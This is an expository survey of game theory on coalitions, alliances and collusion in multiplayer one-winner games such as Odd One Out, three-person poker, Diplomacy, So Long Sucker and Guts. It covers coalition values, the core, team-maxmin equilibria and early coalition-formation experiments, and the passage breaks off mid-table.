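# Coalitions and collusion among AI agents in games with one winner, and how a leading player can be stopped

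## Contests with three or more players and one winner

Some contests have one prize and more than two contestants, such as an election for a single seat or a board game that ends when one player controls most of the board. Two contestants can join forces against a third, but they remain rivals because only one of them can have the prize. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties do, has dealt with such situations since the 1940s. Computer scientists now study them with artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own moves and, in more recent work, negotiate with one another in ordinary language.

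### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A game in the mathematical sense consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. In a zero-sum game the players' gains and losses add up to zero, as they do when friends play poker for money. In a constant-sum game the payoffs add up to some other fixed number, such as a prize of 1. Subtracting an equal share of the prize from every player's payoff turns a constant-sum game into a zero-sum game without changing what anyone ought to do. A winner-take-all game is a constant-sum game in which one player gets the whole prize. If the prize is 1, a player's expected payoff is the probability of winning.

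Games with one winner have a tidy theory when there are only two players. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) explains it with a penalty kick in football, using invented but realistic numbers of goals per ten attempts.

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kicker shoots to the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
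| Kicker shoots left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots to the same side can count on only 5 goals, because the keeper will learn the habit. A keeper who always does the same thing does best by staying in the middle, but may then concede 8. These fixed strategies leave the score undetermined between 5 and 8. The players can close this gap with mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If the kicker shoots right 5/12 of the time, left 5/12 and to the middle 2/12, the expected score is about 7.17 goals whatever the keeper does. A keeper who moves with the same probabilities concedes about 7.17 on average whatever the kicker does.

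John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it always closes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state his minimax theorem for a game with a finite table of payoffs *A* and mixed strategies *x* and *y*:

max over *x* of min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = *V*

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee. The middle is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. The two are equal by the theorem, and *V* is the value of the game.

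John Nash's later concept, the Nash equilibrium, covers any number of players. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies and minimax strategies are the same. A player can therefore work out an equilibrium strategy from the rules alone, play it against any opponent, and be sure of getting at least the value of the game on average. In principle, then, a program does not need to adapt to its opponent, which Hughes and colleagues give as one reason why two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go served AI research so well as benchmarks.

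### What a third player changes

The guarantee depends on there being one opponent. Whatever that opponent gains, the player loses, so the opponent's best play is also the worst that can happen to the player. With three players, the payoffs still add up to a fixed total, so the players cannot gain as a whole. Hughes and colleagues point out that every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient (nobody can gain unless somebody else loses), yet any group smaller than the whole may be able to gain at the expense of the rest.

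Odd One Out is a three-player game small enough to check by hand. The players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. A player whose choice differs from both of the others wins the prize of 1, and if all three choose alike, they share it equally. If everyone chooses by flipping a fair coin, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time, and all three match another quarter of the time, so each player's expected payoff is 1/3. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can do better by changing strategy alone. But if two players agree that one will choose 0 and the other 1, the third player always matches one of them and leaves the other as the odd one out. The pair then takes the whole prize every time, and the third player's expected payoff drops from 1/3 to 0, whatever strategy it uses.

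The two partners' interests also conflict. If the third player can guess who plays 0 and who plays 1, it can decide which partner wins, and each would like to be the winner. Hughes and colleagues call this general kind of situation an alliance dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating against a third, but temptation or fear gives each a reason not to.

Odd One Out is an extreme case. Nash and Shapley calculated the damage in a more realistic game in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*. The deck holds equal numbers of high and low cards, and each of three players pays an ante *a* and receives one card. The players take turns to open with a bet *b* or pass. Once someone has opened, the other two must match the bet or fold and lose the ante. The highest card among those who bet wins the pot, and equal cards split it. If nobody opens, the players take their antes back. When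 the bet equals the ante, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which favours Player 3, who acts last.

| | Expected payoff at equilibrium | Payoff the player can guarantee if the other two combine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −0.0735*a* | −0.0833*a* | 0.0098*a* |
| Player 2 | −0.0479*a* | −0.0568*a* | 0.0089*a* |
| Player 3 | +0.1214*a* | +0.0156*a* | 0.1058*a* |

Each player still has a floor, a payoff that holds even against the other two acting as one, but this floor no longer has to equal the player's equilibrium payoff. Player 3 can lose about seven eighths of the expected profit to a pact between Players 1 and 2, who together gain exactly what Player 3 loses. (Game theorists call the total that a group can guarantee itself by acting together its coalition value.) Player 3 has the best seat and can lose the most to a pact, over ten times as much as either of the others.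 Players 1 and 2 do not need to signal to each other during the hand, as long as each bets according to a plan chosen to fit the other's.

The same paper also shows that one of three players can change the others' payoffs without any pact. When the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, the game has a range of equilibria, and Player 2 earns the same in all of them. Player 2 can therefore shift 0.0071*a* per hand from Player 1 to Player 3, or back, by playing differently. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

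### Coalition, alliance and collusion

A coalition is any set of players considered as acting together, whether or not they have communicated. Nash and Shapley, for example, treat Players 1 and 2 as a coalition to compute what the pair could get. An alliance is an agreement to cooperate that players make during play and that the rules allow. Collusion is coordination that the rules forbid, or that the agents' operators forbid or did not intend. The participants often conceal it.

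Suppose Players 1 and 2 agree before the deal to bet as that calculation prescribes and split the proceeds. They are colluding because, as Nash and Shapley note, the customary ethics of poker rule out side payments and agreements before play. In the board game Diplomacy, an English army can travel from London to Tunis in a single turn if a French fleet completes the chain of ships that carries it. England and France have also pooled their means, quite possibly at a third country's expense, and they may have arranged it privately, but this is an alliance because Diplomacy is built around such deals. An observer who has only a record of play can show that two players acted together, but needs to know the rules and the operators' intentions to call it collusion.

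Usage in the literature is looser than this. For example, the inventors of So Long Sucker use "coalitions" to mean agreements made at the table.

### Diplomacy

In Allan Calhamer's Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 provinces are supply centres, and each centre a power controls supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. After every second turn the players recount their centres. Those who have gained centres may build units, and those who have lost centres must disband them. A power that then holds 18 centres, more than half, wins.

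Players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may meet privately, say anything and sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at the same time, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before deciding whether to keep their own.

The support order makes allies useful. All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a single unit cannot dislodge a single defender. A second unit can give up its own move to support the attack, which makes it two against one and forces the defender to retreat or disband. The supporting unit may belong to another player. Support must match the move it backs, so if a player tells an ally about one attack and then orders another, the ally's turn is wasted. An enemy can usually cut support by attacking the unit that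 gives it.

Deceit is common enough in Diplomacy to appear in the rules' teaching examples. In one example from Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), Russia promises to move its army out of Prussia but orders it to stay. This blocks the German army that was to enter Prussia from Berlin, which in turn blocks the German fleet that was to enter Berlin. Both editions also include the warning that "in order to win the game, a player must eventually stand alone."

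The editions of Diplomacy's rules differ on how a game may end, which matters when comparing experiments. Under the 2008 rules, a game ended when one player held 18 centres or when the players agreed to a draw, which all survivors shared equally. The 2023 rules also allow a game to stop after a set number of turns or hours, in which case the player with the most centres wins. Because draws are possible, Diplomacy is not always winner-take-all, though it is still constant-sum if the survivors split the prize. A known last turn gives allies a deadline for betraying each other. Researchers also distinguish full-press Diplomacy, in which players can exchange messages, from no-press Diplomacy, in which they can communicate only through their moves.

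### So Long Sucker

The game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed So Long Sucker around 1950 so that players would need agreements to win but could seldom win through agreements alone. In the rules published in *So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964), each of four players starts with seven chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player places a chip on the table, either by itself or on top of a pile, then chooses who goes next from among the players whose colour is missing from that pile. If the pile contains all the colours, the next turn goes to the player whose most recent chip is furthest down.

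When two chips of the same colour are played in a row on a pile, the owner of that colour captures the pile, removes one chip from the game, keeps the rest and moves next. Captured chips of other colours are prisoners, which their holder may play, destroy or give away at any time. A player who has no chips when their turn comes is out, unless someone gives them a prisoner. The last player left wins, even with no chips.

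De Carufel and Jerade (2024) show how a typical bargain works in *So Long Sucker*. It is Yellow's turn, and Yellow is short of chips. Red proposes that Yellow put a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red, who will use it to capture another pile and return the yellow chip in that pile. Red needs this help to make the capture. But Yellow has to act first, and once Red holds the yellow chip, Yellow has only Red's promise to return it.

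The twelfth and last rule in Hausner and colleagues' list permits agreements of any form and sets no penalty for breaking them, but it bars players from conferring away from the table or making deals before the game. Two players can therefore form an alliance in front of the others, but making the same promise away from the table would be collusion. In Diplomacy, by contrast, much of the negotiating takes place in private.

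De Carufel and Jerade also describe a variant called Hofstra's, in which each player has five or six chips and there are eight piles. The first player out scores 1 point, the next 2, and the winner 4. The total is constant, but second place now earns more than last, which changes what a losing player will agree to. De Carufel and Jerade's own mathematical results concern the endgame with two players left, when no alliance is possible and they can work out from the chips on the table which positions are won.

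### The questions for an analyst

With three or more players, the analysis has to start from groups. We need to work out what each possible coalition can force whatever the others do, which of the alliances that would benefit their members is likely to form, and when a member does better by leaving. If a player is about to win, we also need to know whether the others can still stop them and who will bear the burden of doing so.

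People who build the players need to work out how a program should choose its moves when the others may unite against it, and whether training can produce agents that make and keep alliances. Agents that run on language models can also make promises and threats in words, so studying them requires a definition of betrayal and a way to count it. A test for collusion has to distinguish it from independent play that looks coordinated. Human players may trust, exploit or gang up on an AI player in ways that other programs would not. It also matters how well behaviour in a game predicts collusion between AI systems in markets or workplaces, and which of the answers to these questions have enough evidence to act on.

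## Working out what a coalition can force

### The value of a coalition

If some of the players in a game act as one, and everyone else also acts as one, only two sides remain and their interests are exactly opposed. The minimax theorem then applies again. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of games with more than two players on this step in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave each coalition *S* a value:

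*v*(*S*) = max over *p* of min over *b* of the expected total payoff to the members of *S*

Here *p* is a joint plan for the members, which assigns a probability to each combination of their actions, and *b* is a combination of actions by the players outside *S*. *Continuous guts poker and numerical optimization of generalized recursive games* (Buck, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to one player facing all the others. The result is the most this player can guarantee, and also the least the others can hold the player to by working together. When the payoffs add up to a fixed prize *C*, the value of *S* and the value of everyone else also add up to *C*. In a three-player game, it is therefore enough to work out what each player can guarantee alone.

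The definition is cautious because it assumes that the outsiders unite against *S*. Often they will not, and *S* will get more. (Game programs that assume united opponents at every move use "paranoid search".) The definition also adds the members' payoffs together, which makes sense only if they can share what they win. In a winner-take-all game, members can share the chance of winning, even though they cannot divide the prize itself.

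In Odd One Out, where the odd player takes the prize and three equal choices share it, two allies who choose opposite actions face these possible results:

| | Third player chooses 0 | Third player chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ally who chooses 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ally who chooses 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third player | 0 | 0 |

So *v* is 0 for one player, 1 for any two, and 1 for all three. (Anyone who programs the game from the general payoff table in Hughes and colleagues should set both parameters, *p* and *q*, to 1. With the printed values, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, an odd player who chooses 0 gets nothing.)

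The allies can take the whole prize without randomness, but they can use it to stop the third player from picking which of them wins. If they secretly toss a coin for the roles before each round, each of them wins half the time whatever the third player does. This is a correlated strategy, a joint plan that links the allies' random choices. If they randomise separately instead, they sometimes make the same choice and lose some or all of the prize. Suppose the third player always makes the same choice and each ally matches it with probability *p*. The allies' joint payoff is 2*p*(1 − *p*) + (2/3)*p*², which peaks at 3/4 when *p* = 3/4. Hughes and colleagues note that this gives each ally 3/8 instead of 1/2, and the learning agents they trained did even worse.

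### The core and the stable set

A division of the prize is in the core if every coalition already receives at least its value, so that no group can do better by acting alone. In Odd One Out, a division (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) would have to satisfy three conditions:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 1

Each player's share appears in two of the three inequalities, so adding them gives 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) ≥ 3. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1, so the core is empty.

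An empty core means that every agreement has a counter-offer. Suppose Players 1 and 2 agree to halve the prize. Player 3, who is left with nothing, can offer Player 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Player 1 now has nothing and can offer Player 3 an even split. Player 3 accepts because 0.5 is better than 0.4, which leaves Player 2 looking for a partner.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution was the stable set. One division dominates another if some coalition can secure its part of the first division by itself and every member of that coalition strictly prefers it. A collection of divisions is stable if no division in it dominates another, and if, for every division outside it, some division inside dominates that one. In Odd One Out, the three equal splits between two players form a stable set:

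(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2)

The first condition holds because moving from any one of these divisions to another benefits only one player, and one player alone can force nothing. The second holds because in any other division of the prize, at least two players get less than 1/2. Otherwise two of them would have exactly 1/2 each, and the division would already be on the list. The two players with less than 1/2 can form a pair and take 1/2 each.

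In another family of stable sets, one player receives a fixed amount below 1/2 and the other two divide the remainder in every possible way. A stable set therefore describes a standard of behaviour that would last once players adopted it, but the theory does not predict which standard they will adopt. It also does not predict which pair will form within the set of three equal splits.

The results for Odd One Out carry over to every three-player game with a fixed prize. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be the players' floors, the payoffs each can guarantee alone, and let *s* be what remains of the prize after subtracting all three. Any two players can hold the third to its floor, so Players 1 and 2 together can secure *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *s*. Any pair can therefore claim the whole surplus *s*, while one player alone can claim none of it. The players are in effect playing Odd One Out for *s* on top of their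 floors, so the core is empty whenever *s* is positive.

In Nash and Shapley's poker game, for instance, the floors are −0.0833*a*, −0.0568*a* and +0.0156*a*, where *a* is the ante. They sum to −0.1245*a* and the game's payoffs sum to zero, so the surplus is 0.1245*a*. If partners can pay each other and split the surplus equally, then with either partner Player 1 loses 0.021*a* per hand, Player 2 wins 0.005*a* and Player 3 wins 0.078*a*. Players 1 and 2 both do better this way than at the equilibrium without pacts. Player 3 would earn 0.121*a* at that equilibrium, and so would prefer that nobody form an alliance, but is better off joining one than being left out.

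### What allies lose without a shared coin

Coalition values assume that members can correlate their choices. Members can do this without talking during play by tossing coins beforehand and memorising the results. Players without such an arrangement must each randomise independently, which can greatly reduce what they are able to force.

Two allies and an opponent each choose 0 or 1. The allies score 1 if they choose the same action and the opponent chooses the other. If the allies use a shared coin toss to decide whether both play 0 or both play 1, the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so they guarantee an average score of 1/2. They cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who tosses a separate fair coin will match their shared choice half the time.

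If the allies randomise separately, choosing 0 with probabilities *y* and *z*, they score with probability *yz* when the opponent plays 1 and (1 − *y*)(1 − *z*) when the opponent plays 0. The product of these two numbers is *y*(1 − *y*) × *z*(1 − *z*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Two separate fair coins achieve 1/4, because they land the same way half the time and the opponent's choice then differs from theirs half the time.

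Allies who have not agreed on anything may score nothing. For example, all three players choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium. The allies score 0, and neither can do better by switching alone because their choices would no longer match.

Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*, studied this loss by comparing what the victim gets at the symmetric equilibrium without a pact, against allies who have agreed on their probabilities but randomise separately, and against allies who share a coin. The table gives results for three games, rescaled to a prize of 1. In Matching, a game from Hughes and colleagues, a player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If all three choose the same, each gets 1/3. The last row is Odd One Out with a third option, where the players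 also share the prize equally if all three choose differently.

| Victim's payoff | No pact | Allies randomise separately | Allies share a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Odd One Out with three options | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/9 |

In Matching, two allies gain nothing from a pact unless they share a coin, because the victim can guarantee a payoff of 1/3 by playing whichever action the allies choose more often on average. Suppose the allies choose 0 with probabilities *y* and *z*, where *y* + *z* ≤ 1. The victim plays 1 and receives 1/3 + (*y* + *z* − 4*yz*)/6, which is at least 1/3 because 4*yz* ≤ (*y* + *z*)² ≤ *y* + *z*. With a shared coin, the allies always match each other and the victim matches them only half the time, so the victim's payoff falls to 1/6.

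The victim needs to know the allies' probabilities to defend itself this way. Without that knowledge, it can guarantee only 1/6 in Matching, even if the allies have no coin, because they may happen to settle on the right action. Neither side can force the result between 1/6 and 1/3, so the game has no value in von Neumann's sense.

With three options in Odd One Out, allies who randomise separately get only part of the benefit of randomising jointly. They can hold the victim to 1/6 if one always plays the first option and the other tosses a coin between the second and third. To reach 1/9, they would have to use all three options equally often between them without ever choosing the same one, which two players randomising separately cannot do. Buck and colleagues found that such intermediate cases never occur in symmetric three-player games with two actions.

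### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the general concept for allies who randomise separately in 1997. In their model, players 1 to *n* − 1 form a team whose members all receive the same payoff *U*, and player *n* is an adversary who wants *U* to be as small as possible. A team-maxmin equilibrium solves

max over *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁ of min over *a*ₙ of *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ)

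where each *s* is one member's own mixed strategy and *a*ₙ is the adversary's action. In the correlated form, the team instead maximises over a single probability distribution covering all combinations of its members' actions. The two concepts give 1/4 and 1/2 in the example with two allies and an opponent. The team-maxmin equilibrium is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team, and apart from degenerate cases it is unique.

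Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) worked out how large the gap between the correlated and uncorrelated values can be in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*. If every player has *m* actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the correlated value is at most *m*ⁿ⁻² times the uncorrelated one. Their proof turns a correlated plan into separate strategies. One team member plays each action as often as the plan calls for it, and each of the other *n* − 2 members chooses uniformly among the actions the plan ever assigns them. Each of those *n* − 2 members chooses the right action at least 1/*m* of the time, so any joint action in the plan keeps at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of its original probability. The team therefore keeps at least that fraction of its payoff.

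The bound is tight. Suppose the team scores only if all its members and the adversary choose the same one of *m* actions. With a shared random draw, the team's *n* − 1 members can guarantee a 1/*m* chance of scoring, but if they draw separately they can guarantee only 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹. With four members and three actions, these chances are 1/3 and 1/81.

Such games are rare among games with random payoffs. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of player count and action count they tested, and in three-player games the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. This average may be a poor guide to contests with one winner, because they have a great deal of structure. In Matching, one of the simplest, the entire gain from a pact comes from the shared coin.

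Correlation also makes the calculation easier. When the game is a single simultaneous move and its payoffs fit in a table, the best correlated plan is the solution to a linear program. Standard software can find it in time polynomial in the size of the table, though the table grows exponentially with the number of allies. Finding the best separate strategies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Basilico and colleagues cite an earlier proof that even approximating the value to within 3/*m*² is hard, even with three players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. The exact solution may also contain irrational probabilities.

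### Allies with private information

In poker and many other games, players move in turn and hold information their allies cannot see, so it matters when the allies can communicate. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) distinguishes teams that can communicate throughout the game, teams that can only plan together beforehand, and teams that can do neither. Poker partners who signal their cards to each other during play belong to the first group, and partners who only agreed before the game how each would bet belong to the second.

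In one example, the adversary secretly picks one of *m* actions, one ally acts as a spy and sees it, and the other ally must name it. The team always succeeds if the spy can send a message, but if the allies can only plan in advance, the second ally has to guess and is right 1/*m* of the time. In the worst cases that Celli and Gatti constructed, communication during play multiplies the team's payoff by the square root of the number of ways the game can end. In their random games, however, the loss from limited communication was extremely small.

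A team that can communicate throughout the game is the easiest to analyse, because it behaves like a single player who sees everything its members see. Its best strategy can be found in polynomial time. A team that can only plan beforehand behaves like a single player who must forget one member's cards when deciding for another, and finding its best plan is NP-hard.

Farina, Celli and colleagues solved this problem for two colluders in several small games in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2021). In their solution, the colluders draw a pair of plans at random from an agreed list before the game. In each pair, one partner's actions are fixed and the other's may be random. The table shows the colluders' expected winnings per hand in two simplified forms of poker. In this version of Kuhn poker, each player gets one card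 from a deck of twelve, and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round of betting, and this version has two ranks of card and allows two raises.

| Game | Victim's position | 1 pair of plans | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | First | 0.0470 | 0.0655 | 0.0663 | 0.0664 |
| Kuhn | Second | 0.0128 | 0.0367 | 0.0376 | 0.0380 |
| Kuhn | Third | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0141 | −0.0140 |
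| Leduc | First | 0.2449 | 0.7037 | 0.7975 | 0.8359 |
| Leduc | Second | 0.2101 | 0.9222 | 0.9695 | 0.9709 |
| Leduc | Third | 0.2449 | 0.7037 | 0.7975 | 0.8359 |

Two or three pairs of plans get the colluders most of what is available, so real players could memorise an almost optimal scheme. A good scheme therefore may not look complicated to someone trying to detect collusion. The colluders still lose a little in Kuhn poker when the victim acts last, much as Player 3 in Nash and Shapley's game keeps a small profit against a pact. The column for one pair of plans understates what partners could achieve without a shared draw, because it fixes one partner's actions, whereas partners acting separately could both randomise. The gain from correlation in Leduc poker is therefore at most the difference between the first and last columns.

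The time it takes to find these strategies depends on more than the size of the game. With the victim in third position, the new algorithm took about 17 seconds on the twelve-card Kuhn game, which has 17,160 endings. A version of Leduc poker with slightly fewer endings took an hour and a half. An earlier exact method solved neither game within six hours.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. Its method converts the team into an equivalent single player with a perfect memory, so that the standard algorithms for two-player poker apply, but the conversion makes the game larger. If the original game has *H* positions and at most *b* actions at each, the new representation grows in proportion to *H*(*b* + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where *k* measures how much the allies' private information differs. The paper also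 shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do much better in general. The method is therefore fast when allies know nearly the same things, but it quickly becomes impractical as each holds more information that the others lack.

### Three-player Guts

Guts is a poker game that people actually play, and mathematicians have solved a simplified version for three players. Each player pays an ante of 1 and looks at their hand. On a count of three, each player either holds or drops. The holder with the best hand takes the pot, and any other holders must each pay an amount equal to that pot into a new one for the next round, so the stakes can rise quickly. If nobody holds, the players get new hands. In the simplified version, a hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and a strategy is a threshold above which the player holds.

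If each player is credited with an equal share of any pot that carries over, then holding a hand that would lose a showdown, instead of dropping it, gains 2 antes if both opponents drop and loses 2 antes if either holds. A player therefore breaks even on such a hand when the chance that both opponents drop is 1/2. If they both drop hands below *t*, that chance is *t*², so the equilibrium threshold is *t* = 1/√2, or about 0.71. At equilibrium, everyone holds the best 29% of hands.

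Two allies can exploit a player who sticks to this threshold if one ally holds every hand and the other drops every hand. The victim drops 71% of the time and loses the ante, for an average loss of 0.71 antes per round. The good hands the victim holds the rest of the time win back an average of 0.62, leaving an overall loss of about 0.09 antes per round. But the allies cannot do this every time, because a victim who expected it would hold every hand above 1/3 and come out ahead by 1/3 of an ante.

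*Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun, 2021) constructs a winning scheme in which one ally occasionally and unpredictably holds regardless of its hand, while the others hold slightly less often to compensate. In the three-player game with rising stakes, a scheme of this kind wins at least 0.4% of the victim's ante. Buck and colleagues (2022) searched numerically for the best scheme and put its profit at about 1.2%, which they compare to the house edge in blackjack. As the number of allies grows, the profit seems to approach 16% of the ante. They also found that no coalition can gain anything under a small rule change called the Weenie rule. Each player can then guarantee the equilibrium payoff of zero, so there is no surplus to divide and the core is no longer empty.

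In a round of ordinary three-player Guts, allies who randomise separately gain nothing by colluding, although the 2022 paper assumed they would. Dichter and Jiang, in *Asynchronous coalition in multi-player games, with applications to guts poker*, found by numerical search that such allies can do no better than use the equilibrium threshold of 1/√2 themselves. Buck and colleagues proved this in 2024. With a shared coin, the allies win a little over half a percent of an ante per round (Dichter and Jiang's abstract gives 0.0058 and their main text about 0.007). All the profit from collusion in a round therefore comes from the shared coin, as it does in Matching.

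These results are for hands drawn independently from a continuous range. In the real card game, one player's cards change the odds for the others, and the analysis of that game is unfinished.

### Allies with unequal payoffs

Team-maxmin equilibrium assumes that allies care only about the team's total, not how it is divided among them. In the Guts scheme, one ally always holds and the other always drops against a victim who plays the equilibrium threshold. The holder wins about 0.79 antes and the dropper loses 0.71. The allies can even this out over time by swapping roles at random, but Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun left open whether the allies have a scheme that none of them would ever be tempted to abandon.

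*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a solution concept that deals with this temptation. A mediator draws a joint action for the team and privately tells each ally only its own part. The team's plan and the adversary's strategy form a co-opetition equilibrium if the adversary's strategy is a best response to the plan and no ally can gain by ignoring the mediator's advice.

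Zhang's main example gives two allies the payoffs of the game of chicken, in which each player can dare or back down. (The adversary has one action that is always better than the other, and can be ignored.)

| | Second ally dares | Second ally backs down |
|---|---|---|
| First ally dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| First ally backs down | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The joint payoff is highest, at 12, when both allies back down. But each would rather dare and get 7, and if both dare they get nothing. Suppose the mediator instead tells both to back down half the time, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to dare and the other to back down. An ally who hears "back down" knows that the other has received the same advice with probability 2/3. Obeying is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and daring is worth 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so the ally gains nothing by disobeying. An ally who hears "dare" knows that the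 other will back down, and prefers 7 to 6. The expected joint payoff is 10.5, more than the allies get in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

Zhang also shows that the loss from ignoring differences between allies can be unbounded, but the result relies on a series of games whose payoffs grow without limit. It also assumes that both allies break the agreement at the same moment. If only one does, the pair in the example still gets 9.

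A co-opetition equilibrium always exists, but finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if each ally's incentive to deviate is always proportional to the team's. Two poker players who pool their winnings and split them 60 to 40 meet this condition, so linear programming can find their best plan for any game small enough to write out as a table.

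Rivals for a single prize usually have conflicting interests, since one ally's win is the other's loss. They may still have a plan that both will follow. In Odd One Out, suppose the allies secretly toss a coin to decide which of them plays 0 and which plays 1, and the third player chooses at random. The ally assigned 0 knows that the other will play 1, and wins half the time by following the plan. Switching to 1 would give that ally a third of the prize half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of only 1/6.

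## Predicting which alliance forms and when it breaks

When any two of three players can take the whole prize, every pair has the same coalition value, so the values do not indicate which pair will ally. In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists and sociologists proposed extra assumptions to predict this, and psychologists tested some of them on groups of three students playing for points.

### The size principle

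The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that players form coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning. In a zero-sum game, an unnecessary member takes a share of the winnings and leaves one fewer loser to take from. If any three of five equal players can win a fixed prize, three allies who split it equally get 1/3 each, and adding a fourth cuts each share to 1/4.

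Riker's proof assumes a zero-sum game between rational players who have perfect information and can pay one another. Even under these assumptions, the principle can allow several coalitions. Suppose five parties hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 of the 100 seats in a parliament. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority, and the two smallest cannot help another party reach one, since even 40 + 5 + 4 falls short of 51. The principle allows all three pairs of large parties, because each pair needs both its members to win.

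How partners share power can determine which alliance forms. If they share it in proportion to their seats, the 26-seat party gets 39% with the largest party but 51% with the 25-seat party. The 25-seat party gets 38% with the largest party and 49% with the 26-seat party. These two parties therefore prefer each other, and the largest party stays out of government.

The assumption of perfect information is harder to meet. Eric Browne pointed out in 1971 that party leaders who cannot count on all their members' votes have a reason to want a larger coalition. In the game with five equal players, suppose each ally keeps its promise with probability *p*, and at least three must do so to win. A member's expected share is the coalition's chance of winning divided by the number of members. When *p* is 0.9, members expect 0.243 each in a coalition of three and 0.237 in a coalition of four. When *p*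 is 0.8, they expect 0.171 and 0.205. Adding a fourth ally raises each member's expected share whenever *p* is below 8/9. A spare ally may therefore be useful in Diplomacy, where players write their orders in secret.

### Which two of three?

The sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of triads, or groups of three, in 1956. He assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one, that everyone wants to control as many others as possible, and that allies add their strengths. Suppose the players' strengths are 4, 3 and 2. The strongest player would control either partner, so it has no preference. The middle player would be junior to the strongest but senior to the weakest, so it prefers the weakest. The weakest would be junior to either partner, so it has no preference. Caplow therefore expected the weakest player to ally with either of the others.

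Jerome Chertkoff later used these preferences to predict how often each alliance forms. If players with no preference choose at random, the two weaker players choose each other with probability 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the strongest and weakest choose each other with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If players who fail to match try again, the two weaker players should form 2/3 of all alliances, and the strongest and weakest should form 1/3.

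William Gamson reached a similar prediction in 1961 from the way allies divide a prize. He argued that players expect a share in proportion to what they bring, and therefore look for the cheapest coalition that wins. For a prize of 100 points, his rule gives these shares:

| Alliance | Player with 4 | Player with 3 | Player with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 67 | 0 | 33 |
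| 3 and 2 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The two weaker players each do best with the other, so they should unite.

Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in 1957 on 30 trios of male students, using a simple board race. All players moved on the same roll of a die, each advancing by the number rolled times their own weight, so the player with the largest weight was certain to win unless others joined forces. Two players could combine their weights once they agreed how to divide the 100-point prize, and they could not break the alliance during that game. Each trio played 18 games, three with each of six sets of weights. Shelly's *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions* (1968) reproduces the counts, and five sets are shown here.

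| Weights of A, B and C | A with B | A with C | B with C | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
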